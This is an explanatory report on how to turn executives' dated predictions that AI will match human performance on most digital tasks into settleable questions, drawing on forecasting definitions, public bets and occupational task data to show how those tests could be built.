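# Testing dated predictions that AI will match top human performance on most digital tasks

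## What the predictions say and what a test must settle

A dated prediction about AI is a claim that AI will reach a stated ability by a stated date. Since early 2025, several heads of AI companies have made such predictions about digital tasks, meaning work that a person can do entirely on a computer, such as drafting a contract or reconciling a set of accounts. Some of these predictions fall due at the end of 2026. Four that run into 2027 come from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Elon Musk, the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their wording differs enough that one AI system could make some of them true and others false on the same day, so they don't amount to a single forecast that AI will match office workers by 2027.

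### Wording and due dates

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made his prediction in a video interview with the Financial Times. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then discussed white-collar work done at a computer, naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him directly. Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), is dated 12 February 2026. Counting from that date, the prediction falls due between 12 February and 12 August 2027.

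The starting date needs stating because press coverage has made it unclear. In May 2026, Mint reported the 18-month forecast without dating the interview, so a reader counting from that article would arrive at November 2027. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) subtracted the elapsed time and found 9 to 15 months left.

Suleyman had previously given a later date for a prediction in nearly the same words. When the interviewer Marina Mogilko asked him about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, he spoke of "human-level performance at most tasks", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* reports that he agreed with a five-year estimate. The dates may differ because "professional tasks" is a narrower set than "tasks" and AI will master it sooner, or because he spoke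 loosely on one of the two occasions. A tester cannot tell which, and should score the February prediction as worded.

On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted in a single sentence on the social network X that AI would be capable of "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" by the end of the next year, meaning by 31 December 2027. Raj (2026), in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*, reprints the post and the exchange around it. Musk was talking with Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, about AI that finds and exploits security holes by itself, and Rauch had just remarked that people were running out of things to say AI can't do. Musk listed no professions and gave no measure of success. Raj's opening line paraphrases the prediction as "anything digital that humans can", which is a much easier target than a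 superhuman level.

Anthropic put its prediction in a government filing, and the wording is the fullest of the four. On 6 March 2025 the company answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas on an AI action plan. In the filing Anthropic (2025) gave "powerful AI" four properties:

- intellectual ability that equals or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines;
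- command of every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet;
- the ability to reason alone through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a very capable employee would;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The company wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary of the filing on its website, Anthropic was firmer, saying it expected that they "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If no such system exists at the end of 2027, the website's prediction will be false, but the filing's will not be disproved, because it gave only an earliest date. The filing's introduction gives a third date, stating without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends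 in January 2029.

Amodei's best-known phrase comes from an interview with the Wall Street Journal in Davos on 21 January 2025. He spoke of AI systems that are "better than almost all humans at almost everything", and eventually better than all humans at everything, including robotics. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) reports that he did not know if it would be 2027, found a longer wait plausible, and did not expect it to take "a whole bunch longer". The article's headline keeps the year but omits these hedges. According to Semafor's summary, he wrote in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could be two years away, which points to early 2028. The Davos remark barely qualifies as a dated prediction because it sets no firm deadline. Anyone testing it would have to choose one and state that the choice was their own.

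Other people in the field have named similar years. According to the forum post *2025 in AI predictions*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected "very roughly" something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. The post also quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who called it "near guaranteed" that models will be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028.

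### Five points of difference

| | Suleyman | Musk | Anthropic | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system | "an AI" | "AI" | systems with four listed properties | "AI systems" |
| Which tasks | professional work at a computer | anything digital | intellectual work, all digital interfaces, equipment under digital control | almost everything, with robotics later |
| Which humans | no group named; "human-level" | no group named; "superhuman" | Nobel Prize winners; a highly capable employee | almost all humans |
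| What share | most, if not all | all | most disciplines; all interfaces | almost all |
| What date | February to August 2027 | 31 December 2027 | "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 (filing); late 2026 or early 2027 (website) | 2027 or somewhat later |

Suppose a tester draws up 100 digital tasks, and in both August and December 2027 the best AI matches an ordinary professional on 85 of them and outperforms the best specialists on 40. Suleyman's sentence about human-level performance then holds, at least if "most" means more than half. Musk's prediction fails, because he wrote "anything", so one counterexample would be enough to refute it, and this test produces 60.

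Which humans the AI is compared with can matter even more than the share. Most people could not draft a merger agreement, so an AI could be better at it than almost all humans and still be worse than nearly every corporate lawyer. Read literally, Amodei's phrase therefore sets a lower standard than it seems to in any specialised trade. Anthropic's comparison with Nobel Prize winners is at the other extreme, but a Nobel Prize is little evidence of how well someone would do a company's payroll.

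None of the four predictions specifies whether the AI must be on public sale, whether one system must do everything or several specialised ones may share the work, or what a task may cost. Some forecasters in *2025 in AI predictions* are more exact. Nikola Jurkovic predicts AI that is better than humans at more than 95% of current intellectual labour, with the end of 2029 as his median date. Andrew Critch gives 75% odds that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to replace the human in most jobs, weighted by power, for less than a human costs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel picks one job, doing the taxes for his own small business, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. His standard is what a competent general manager could do in a week, and his median date is 2028. Patel's prediction covers very little of the economy, but two people who disagreed about AI could probably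 agree on whether it had come true.

### Ability, use and replacement

Most discussion of these predictions mixes three claims: that AI can do a task, that businesses use AI for it, and that AI replaces the worker who did it. Suleyman's own wording is ambiguous. "Human-level performance" refers to ability, but "fully automated" could describe either what AI will be able to do or what offices will have handed over to it. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, expresses a wish that the interviewer had asked him which he meant.

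Much of the press took Suleyman to mean that AI would replace workers. Tom's Hardware ran a headline about AI replacing every white-collar job, and Fortune (2026) gave law and business graduates 18 months until they were "out of luck". In June 2026 Suleyman drew what he called a "very important distinction" between tasks and jobs on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. His position on jobs had hardly changed, since he had spoken of tasks in February too, although several outlets called this a reversal. He does seem to have retreated on tasks. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that he now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks, which is much less than fully automating them. The later, softer version does not change what he predicted in February,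 though a scorer might fairly record both.

Evidence about how much people use AI, or how many workers it replaces, cannot settle a claim about what it can do. Mint cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on narrow jobs such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. This is evidence about adoption, and firms may leave a capable system idle because of liability, cost or habit, or adopt a mediocre one because it is cheap. Mint also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took about 20% longer with AI than without it. This study comes closer to measuring ability, but it tested people working with the tools of early 2025, while a prediction for 2027 concerns later systems that do the whole task.

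Job losses are an even less direct measure of what AI can do. Mint reported in May 2026 that the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted about 49,135 job cuts attributed to AI so far that year. Such a count depends on the reasons employers give. An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or make cuts because of AI and give another reason. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". His admission counts against a forecast about jobs but doesn't show what AI can do.

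A job also involves more than its list of tasks. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that automation forecasts show how little people appreciate what other people's work involves, and suggests that faster output could create more co-ordination and decision-making. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects new and harder tasks to appear as AI takes over existing ones, The Decoder reports. Amodei made a separate prediction about replacement in May 2025, when he warned that AI could take up to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, with unemployment of as much as 20%. TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* sets that warning beside Suleyman's interview. Labour statistics can test Amodei's prediction, but testing the claims about ability requires giving AI the work and comparing the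 result with what people produce.

### Terms from testing

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. If a traveller asks about a train to Lyon, a plain chatbot explains how to book one, while an agent opens the railway's website, compares departures, fills in the form and saves the ticket.

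The agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score higher with a better harness, so a result reported without the harness is incomplete.

A task suite, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. A practical driving test is one example, with a set of manoeuvres and a marking sheet. Passing it is evidence of general driving ability only to the extent that the manoeuvres resemble driving on real roads.

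A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. For example, if a recipe promises dinner in twenty minutes, the baseline is how long thirty home cooks took when timed. Their times would be shorter if timing started after the chopping.

A percentile gives a position within a group. A child at the 80th percentile for height is taller than about 80 in 100 children of the same age, but would be at a lower percentile within a youth basketball squad. "Top 20%" therefore means at or above the 80th percentile of some reference group. For preparing a tax return, the top 20% of working accountants is a much higher standard than the top 20% of all adults.

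### The order of work

Each choice in a test limits the next one, so the order is worth keeping.

1. Write the question. Fix the speaker's exact words and the deadline, decide whether the claim concerns ability, use or replacement, and set down resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the prediction came true. All of this has to happen before anyone sees a score.
2. List the digital tasks that the prediction covers, and decide how much each one counts.
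3. Set the human level, which takes both a reference group and a percentile within it.
4. Choose the task suites. A tester who starts here lets the suites that happen to exist define the prediction, and may end up measuring programming when Suleyman also named project management.
5. Run the test with a named model and harness, under conditions that match those of the human baseline. More than one run before the deadline is useful. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research in which AI improved broadly across workplace tasks and not in sudden shocks, so an early run should give some idea of the distance left.
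6. Give the verdict under the rules from step 1, including the verdict that the wording was too vague to score.

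## Turning a prediction into a question that can be settled

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a single survey of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even under one definition, changing how the survey asked the question shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years. People with similar training and the same data still disagree after they have agreed on a definition, but better wording allows them to find out later who was right.

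Some predictions come with no criteria. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that Benaich gave no definition. Benaich scores his own predictions every year and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

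### What the criteria have to fix

Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so the criteria must state whether an unreleased system counts. If it does, the developer may be the only source of evidence, so an outside tester is better off counting only systems that customers can buy or download by the due date. The criteria should also state whether a single system must do all the tasks. A claim about general intelligence probably requires this, but a claim about professional work doesn't, because a firm can review contracts with one product and reconcile accounts with another.

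The odds depend heavily on which tasks the prediction covers. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects estimates from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. In June 2026 it showed a 76% chance that AI would match the average accountant at tax preparation by January 2028, but only a 27% chance of AGI before 2028. The next section covers how to choose and weight the tasks.

"Most" needs a number and a unit. It ordinarily means more than half, but "most, if not all" suggests a share much closer to all. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) restates Suleyman's prediction as human-level performance on "most professional tasks", which makes the target easier by omitting "if not all". The unit can be tasks, hours of work or whole occupations.

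A definition of "human-level" needs to specify a year as well as a reference group and a percentile, because accountants who use AI will become faster and more accurate. A tester who compares the AI of 2027 with the accountants of 2027 is partly comparing AI with AI. Fixing the human standard at an earlier year avoids this.

The criteria also have to set the tools and the time allowed. Another entry in AI Digest's list reads "AGI performs any computer-based task in 1 hour by end of 2026", with a probability of 30%. The hour could be how long a person would need for the task or how long the AI is allowed, and these are very different tests. The 30% is also higher than the 27% for AGI a year later, which suggests that the forecasters on the two questions had different things in mind. Good criteria give the AI and the person the same files and software, set a time limit for each, and state whether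 anyone may correct the AI during the task.

A cost ceiling matters because a developer can often get a better result by running the model many times and keeping the best attempt. If drafting a contract costs $200,000 in computing, the AI can do the task, but no law firm would use it at that price. The ceiling should therefore be high for a claim about ability and close to a worker's pay for a claim that AI will replace the worker. In both cases, the cost should include failed attempts and the wages of anyone who checks the output.

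The question needs one deadline for the system and a later one for the evidence, because a model that goes on sale a week before the deadline can't be seriously tested in time. The usual solution is to admit only systems available on the first date and to accept results about them for some months afterwards. A tester should save the exact model version and harness, since developers update and withdraw models.

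The criteria should name the person or panel that will decide whether the prediction came true, or at least the method of choosing them. The speaker, the speaker's company and its competitors all have an interest in the verdict. An odd number of judges prevents a tie.

Finally, a suitable test may not exist when the date arrives. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the top systems all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. A suite chosen in early 2026 could be useless by late 2027. Under the criteria, the prediction could then count as false, count as unsettled, or be judged by a new test that the judges commission. Counting it as false is unfair if the only problem is that nobody paid for a test, but counting it as unsettled rewards speakers who predict things that are hard to measure.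 Commissioning a test is the best option if there is money for it.

### Averages and minimums

Suppose that ten occupations count equally and that an AI reaches the required standard on 95% of the tasks in nine of them and on 60% in the tenth. Its average is

(9 × 95% + 60%) ÷ 10 = 91.5%.

The AI passes if the criterion is "90% of all tasks" but fails if it is "90% of tasks in every occupation". People in the tenth occupation would find it absurd to say the AI had passed, since it fails at two-fifths of their work. Its score in that occupation could fall to 45% without bringing the average below 90%.

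An average also depends on how the occupations are weighted against each other. If the tenth occupation employs twice as many people as each of the others and counts double, the average falls to 88.6% and the AI fails under both wordings. A minimum for every occupation doesn't depend on those weights, but a single difficult occupation can keep the AI from passing.

The choice between the two wordings matters most when the required share is high. If "most" has its ordinary meaning of more than half, this AI passes under both, because even its worst score is 60%. A tester who uses that meaning can worry less about averages than one who requires 90%.

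### LEAP: a full definition and a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains one of the most complete definitions in use. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets these conditions:

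- it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation across all sectors;
- it can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation;
- running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The definition covers nearly all desk work and doesn't depend on any test that might saturate. It fixes the reference group, the percentile, the base year and the price. But nobody has measured AI against strong professionals in every desk occupation, and doing so would be very expensive. The institute therefore asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists.

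A panel vote can settle a forecast when no measurement exists, but the forecast then becomes partly a prediction of how the panelists will vote. They might agree too early because a new model impressed them, or too late because they had not looked at the occupations in which it was strongest. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year survey, so if AGI arrives in the 2040s, someone will have to assemble a panel again.

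An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand this kind of forecast. It offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. A forecaster who expects 30% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario may still be almost certain that it won't happen, because she expects those panelists to be wrong. The institute revised its report after the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* criticised the question's framing. Wave 8 avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority, although that is still not quite the probability that the system exists.

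The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, though news reports tend to quote it without that condition. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some years after 2050.

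A footnote to the same article shortens the definition to a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This sets a higher standard for human performance, because the top performer in a trade is well above its 90th percentile. It is less strict in other respects because it has no cost ceiling and no requirement for each occupation, so the AI in the ten-occupation example could satisfy "the vast majority" with its 91.5%. The full definition should be used, since the institute reports the forecasts under it. Lee shortens it differently, to beating the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, and also leaves out "every occupation". Anyone who quotes LEAP's median years should include that phrase.

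### Metaculus: a set of named tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, and both require one system to pass several named tests. The easier question concerns "weakly general" AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
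- at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can only resolve with common sense;
- a 75th-percentile mark on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

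The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers settles the question. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide any dispute by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later.

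Most of these tests specify a number, so two people who disagree about AI in general could still agree on whether a system passed. But the tests may be poor proxies for general ability. None of them resembles managing a project or preparing accounts. They can also delay a verdict for reasons unrelated to ability. A company may have no interest in an old Atari game, and one that trains models on much of the internet would struggle to prove that its data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

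The harder question concerns "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which mirrors it on another forecasting site, describes tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. One is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Another requires a robot to assemble a model car. The robotics requirement makes this question a poor guide to predictions about digital tasks, because an AI could do all office work and still fail to build the car. Some forecasters doubt that even this list is enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market, put the probability at 76% that the AI which settles the question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

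In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for general AI, from about 1,900. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The earliest of these dates had already passed, which is possible because the rules for weakly general AI let judges decide later that an existing system qualified, though some forecasters may not have updated their numbers.

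A year earlier, the median was 17 October 2027 for the weakly general AI question, which Anthony (2020) posed in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and June 2033 for the harder question about general AI. The median for general AI moved forward by more than two and a half years, while the median for weakly general AI moved by about six weeks. One plausible reason is that the easier question now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone runs the four tests.

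### Marcus and Brundage: ten tasks and a panel

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, whose prediction for 2027 appeared in the previous section. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks that involve no physical action. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

They describe four of the tasks as things ordinary adults might be expected to do, such as following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game within hours. Two need expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and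 translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify.

An AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four, and at least one of those two would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality. The outcome of the bet could therefore depend on whether a few judges think a novel deserves a Pulitzer, which is the kind of argument that resolution criteria are supposed to prevent.

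Marcus and Brundage accepted this risk and gave the judges, whom both must agree on, "broad discretion". The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will decide whether a task was feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide. They should not count a task as failed merely because nobody had tried it. That protects Brundage from the problem with the Atari game, but the judges may have to rule on something no system has yet done. The AI may be partly tailored to each task, as long as the ten tasks don't need ten completely separate systems.

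Even the proofs task, which sounds exact, needed revision. After a mathematician raised concerns, the two bettors added that the test should use 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and require success on all of them. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results the AI can reach by reading a limited number of further pages. The bet still lists that page limit as "to be announced".

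Bettors can also write a rule for every item in advance. One item in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, with the result shown in a public document. Two people who distrust each other can settle that item without a panel. However, a model could pass it without being much use at work, which a panel with discretion could take into account.

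If Brundage loses he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of his. An ordinary bettor on Brundage's side would need to be about 91% sure of winning to accept those stakes. According to the bet's text, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. Each man has promised to donate his full sum whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. Forecasters were far less confident in Brundage. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance on 6 January 2025, based on only 54 forecasters. That figure is now old, and AI has improved a great deal since. The same page gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance for the proofs task, so the prize-calibre tasks probably account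 for much of the doubt.

### Suleyman's sentence as three questions

Suleyman's prediction gives a fairly clear date but almost no other terms that a judge could apply. The three questions below share some terms. The due date is 12 August 2027, the end of his 18 months. Any system on public sale by then counts, several systems may divide the work, and evidence about them is admissible until 12 February 2028. The AI and the professionals get the same files, software and time limit, and the human standard is fixed at its 2025 level. Someone who expects the prediction to come true picks one judge, a sceptic picks another, and those two choose a third.

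- Lenient: can AI do more than half of the computer tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, taken together, as well as a newly qualified person in the same occupation, if a human may correct it once per task? There is no cost ceiling.
- Middle: can AI do at least 80% of the tasks in all professional occupations that people practise mainly at a computer, and more than half of the tasks in each, as well as the median working professional? Nobody may help it after the initial instructions, and it may cost up to five times as much as the professional.
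- Strict: can AI do at least 90% of the tasks in every one of those occupations as well as a professional at the 80th percentile, without help and for no more than the professional would cost?

If an occupation has no suitable test, the judges commission a sample of tasks from people who work in it. If they can't, they settle the lenient question without that occupation, provided at least two of the four remain. The other questions stay unsettled unless the existing results already rule out a yes.

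The lenient question takes "most" in its ordinary sense and covers only the occupations Suleyman named. The middle question gives some weight to "if not all", and it rules out help to give some weight to "fully automated". The strict question treats "if not all" as nearly a promise and takes "human-level" to mean the level of someone a client would be pleased to hire. Suleyman never mentioned the top 20%, so if AI failed only the strict question, that would be weak evidence against his prediction. The strict question is most useful for comparing his prediction with predictions of top performance.

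When every occupation is tested, any AI that passes a harder version of the question also passes the easier ones, so the three verdicts can't contradict each other. The middle version includes a minimum for each occupation to ensure this. Without it, an AI could reach 80% overall and still fail at most of the work of the four occupations in the lenient version. An AI with the scores from the ten-occupation example would pass the middle version if it met the other terms, but it would fail the strict version because of the tenth occupation.

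LEAP's median year of 2050 is not a forecast for any of these questions, because its definition sets a higher percentile than even the strict version and covers non-physical occupations beyond the professions, although it is more generous on cost. An expert could accept LEAP's median and still expect Suleyman's prediction to pass the lenient question in 2027. A tester who must publish a single verdict should use the middle question and announce that choice before any results come in.

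## Deciding which digital tasks count and how much each weighs

Each of the three versions of Suleyman's prediction concerns whether AI can do a given share of the tasks in certain occupations. To calculate that share, a tester needs a list of the tasks and a rule for how much each one counts. Testers who write their own list will probably favour work that is easy to describe and mark, so it is safer to start from a list compiled for another purpose.

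### Two official lists of work

The US government classifies paid work using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification and Coding Structure* (2017) lists 23 major groups, such as management and legal work, which divide into 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed ones. The bureau's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification 2028* (2024) describes the next revision, so a test that runs into 2028 should specify which version it uses.

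The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes what people in each occupation do. It splits some SOC occupations further, for a total of 1,016. Its tasks for accountants include preparing adjusting journal entries. Release 30.2 contains 18,797 task statements, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), or roughly 20 for each occupation that has a list. Workers in the occupation rate each task's importance on a five-point scale and report how often they do it, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O\*NET also records each task's relevance, which is the share of those workers who do it at all.

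The list has gaps. According to an archived O\*NET page from 2020, only 923 of the 1,016 occupations had task statements, and *Who Delegates to AI?* leaves out 846 statements in the newer release because they had no valid importance rating. O\*NET also updates only some occupations at a time. According to its release notes, release 31.0 updated the task ratings of 205 occupations and left the rest unchanged.

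The statements also differ greatly in size. For tax preparers, preparing "simple to complex tax returns" is a single task, although it involves collecting documents, calculating income, entering data and talking to the client. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) used a language model to split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller ones, about five for each original.

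### Labelling tasks as digital or physical

Reading nearly 19,000 task statements by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model classify them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model from Anthropic one task at a time and asked whether the task "primarily requires digital work or physical work". The model had to pick one and justify the choice in a sentence.

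Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) labelled whole occupations as digital or not for *GDPval*, a task suite from OpenAI. They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task. They then counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's ratings.

Whether to select tasks or occupations depends on the prediction. Suleyman spoke of professional work at a computer, so a tester can select occupations with a cut-off like GDPval's and then count only the digital tasks in them. Musk wrote "anything digital", which also includes the digital tasks of mostly physical occupations, such as a massage therapist's treatment records.

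A cut-off makes labelling errors more serious. If the true digital share of an occupation is 55% and the model wrongly labels another 10% of its tasks as digital, the occupation passes a 60% cut-off that it should fail. Language models are prone to this kind of error. Dominski and colleagues had models from three companies rate how much of each task AI could do. The models ranked the tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between pairs of models, but some gave much higher ratings overall than others. A model could likewise rank tasks correctly by how digital they are and still label too many or too few as digital.

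Neither research team fully checked its digital labels. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their digital shares rose with the amount of non-routine thinking in an occupation and fell with manual work. This is the expected pattern, but it doesn't show that any particular label is correct. Wang and colleagues report no check of these labels, and they name the labeller as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and 3.5 in another. In a better check, two people who know an occupation would label a random sample of its tasks without seeing the model's answers. The tester should then publish how often the model's labels differed from theirs and in which direction.

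### Borderline tasks

A borderline task can be counted as digital if an employer would accept the work from someone who never came to the office. By this test, phone calls, video meetings and email negotiations are digital, but showing a client round a building is not.

Existing suites often leave such work out. GDPval excludes communication between people, along with tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. These exclusions make a suite easier to run, but they remove much of what project managers do. A tester who makes the same exclusions should say that the result covers only work a person can do alone from a complete set of files.

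Persuasion is difficult because the result depends partly on the other person. A customer may refuse to negotiate with a machine however well it argues, so the criteria have to state whether the other side knows it is dealing with AI. Legal authority can also prevent AI from completing a task it has the ability to do, as when the law lets only a licensed accountant sign an audit. For a claim about ability, it makes sense to count the audit work and leave out the signature. Dominski and colleagues rate these obstacles separately from the technical ones. For each subtask, they ask whether people keep an advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or unwritten expert judgement.

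The test should keep private company context, because few professionals work without it. The fair comparison is with a capable new employee, who gets the company's files and can ask colleagues questions. Leaving out all context would change what the test measures. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the background from GDPval's instructions, models did worse.

Another approach is to keep borderline tasks but give them less weight. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) takes 25% off a task's score for an interpersonal context and makes a further deduction for legal liability. This is a poor rule for testing a dated prediction because it assumes that AI will do badly at work the test should examine. In the same study, a keyword search flagged 632 of 4,577 tasks (13.8%) for at least one deduction, and a broader search flagged 1,142 (25%). With that many tasks in dispute,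 a tester should publish one result with the borderline tasks and one without.

### What existing task suites cover

The Wang study, published in March 2026, found that existing benchmark suites are far from a fair sample of work. The researchers compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 O\*NET occupations. For the larger benchmarks, they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks to examine. They then used GPT-5 to match each task to occupational domains and to skills such as getting information or coordinating with others.

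Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominated the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put this domain at 7.6% of US employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 3.4% for May 2024, the same year as the study's employment data, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. By either figure, programming's share of the benchmarks is far larger than its share of the labour market.

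Three other domains are largely digital but have few test tasks:

| Domain | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The 88% for management may be too high. The labelling prompt allowed only "digital" or "physical", and a model limited to those labels might well call a staff meeting digital. But even if the true figure were half that, 1.4% of the examples would be a very small share for a domain that employs about 7% of US workers.

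All 43 benchmarks together reached 56.5% of the work domains. This appears to mean that 13 of the 23 major groups had at least one matching task, since every domain score in the study's table is a multiple of 1/23. If so, the figure is not the share of all work covered, and legal work counts as covered despite its 0.3%. Some of the missing groups may be physical trades that don't matter for a digital prediction. GDPval reached the most groups of any single benchmark, at 11, or 47.8%.

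Coverage within an occupation is thinner. By OpenAI's count, the 220 public GDPval tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or about 14%. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 to 0.93 in occupations where its questions cover only one or two of the six to eleven relevant work activities, so those scores are weak evidence of performance on the rest of the job.

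The benchmarks covered skills more broadly, at 85.4%, but most of the effort went into getting information and working with computers. Few tasks involved interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues think developers prefer work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. They also acknowledge that better programming could help AI with other kinds of work, since software is useful almost everywhere. A tester should measure that benefit in the other occupations rather than assume it.

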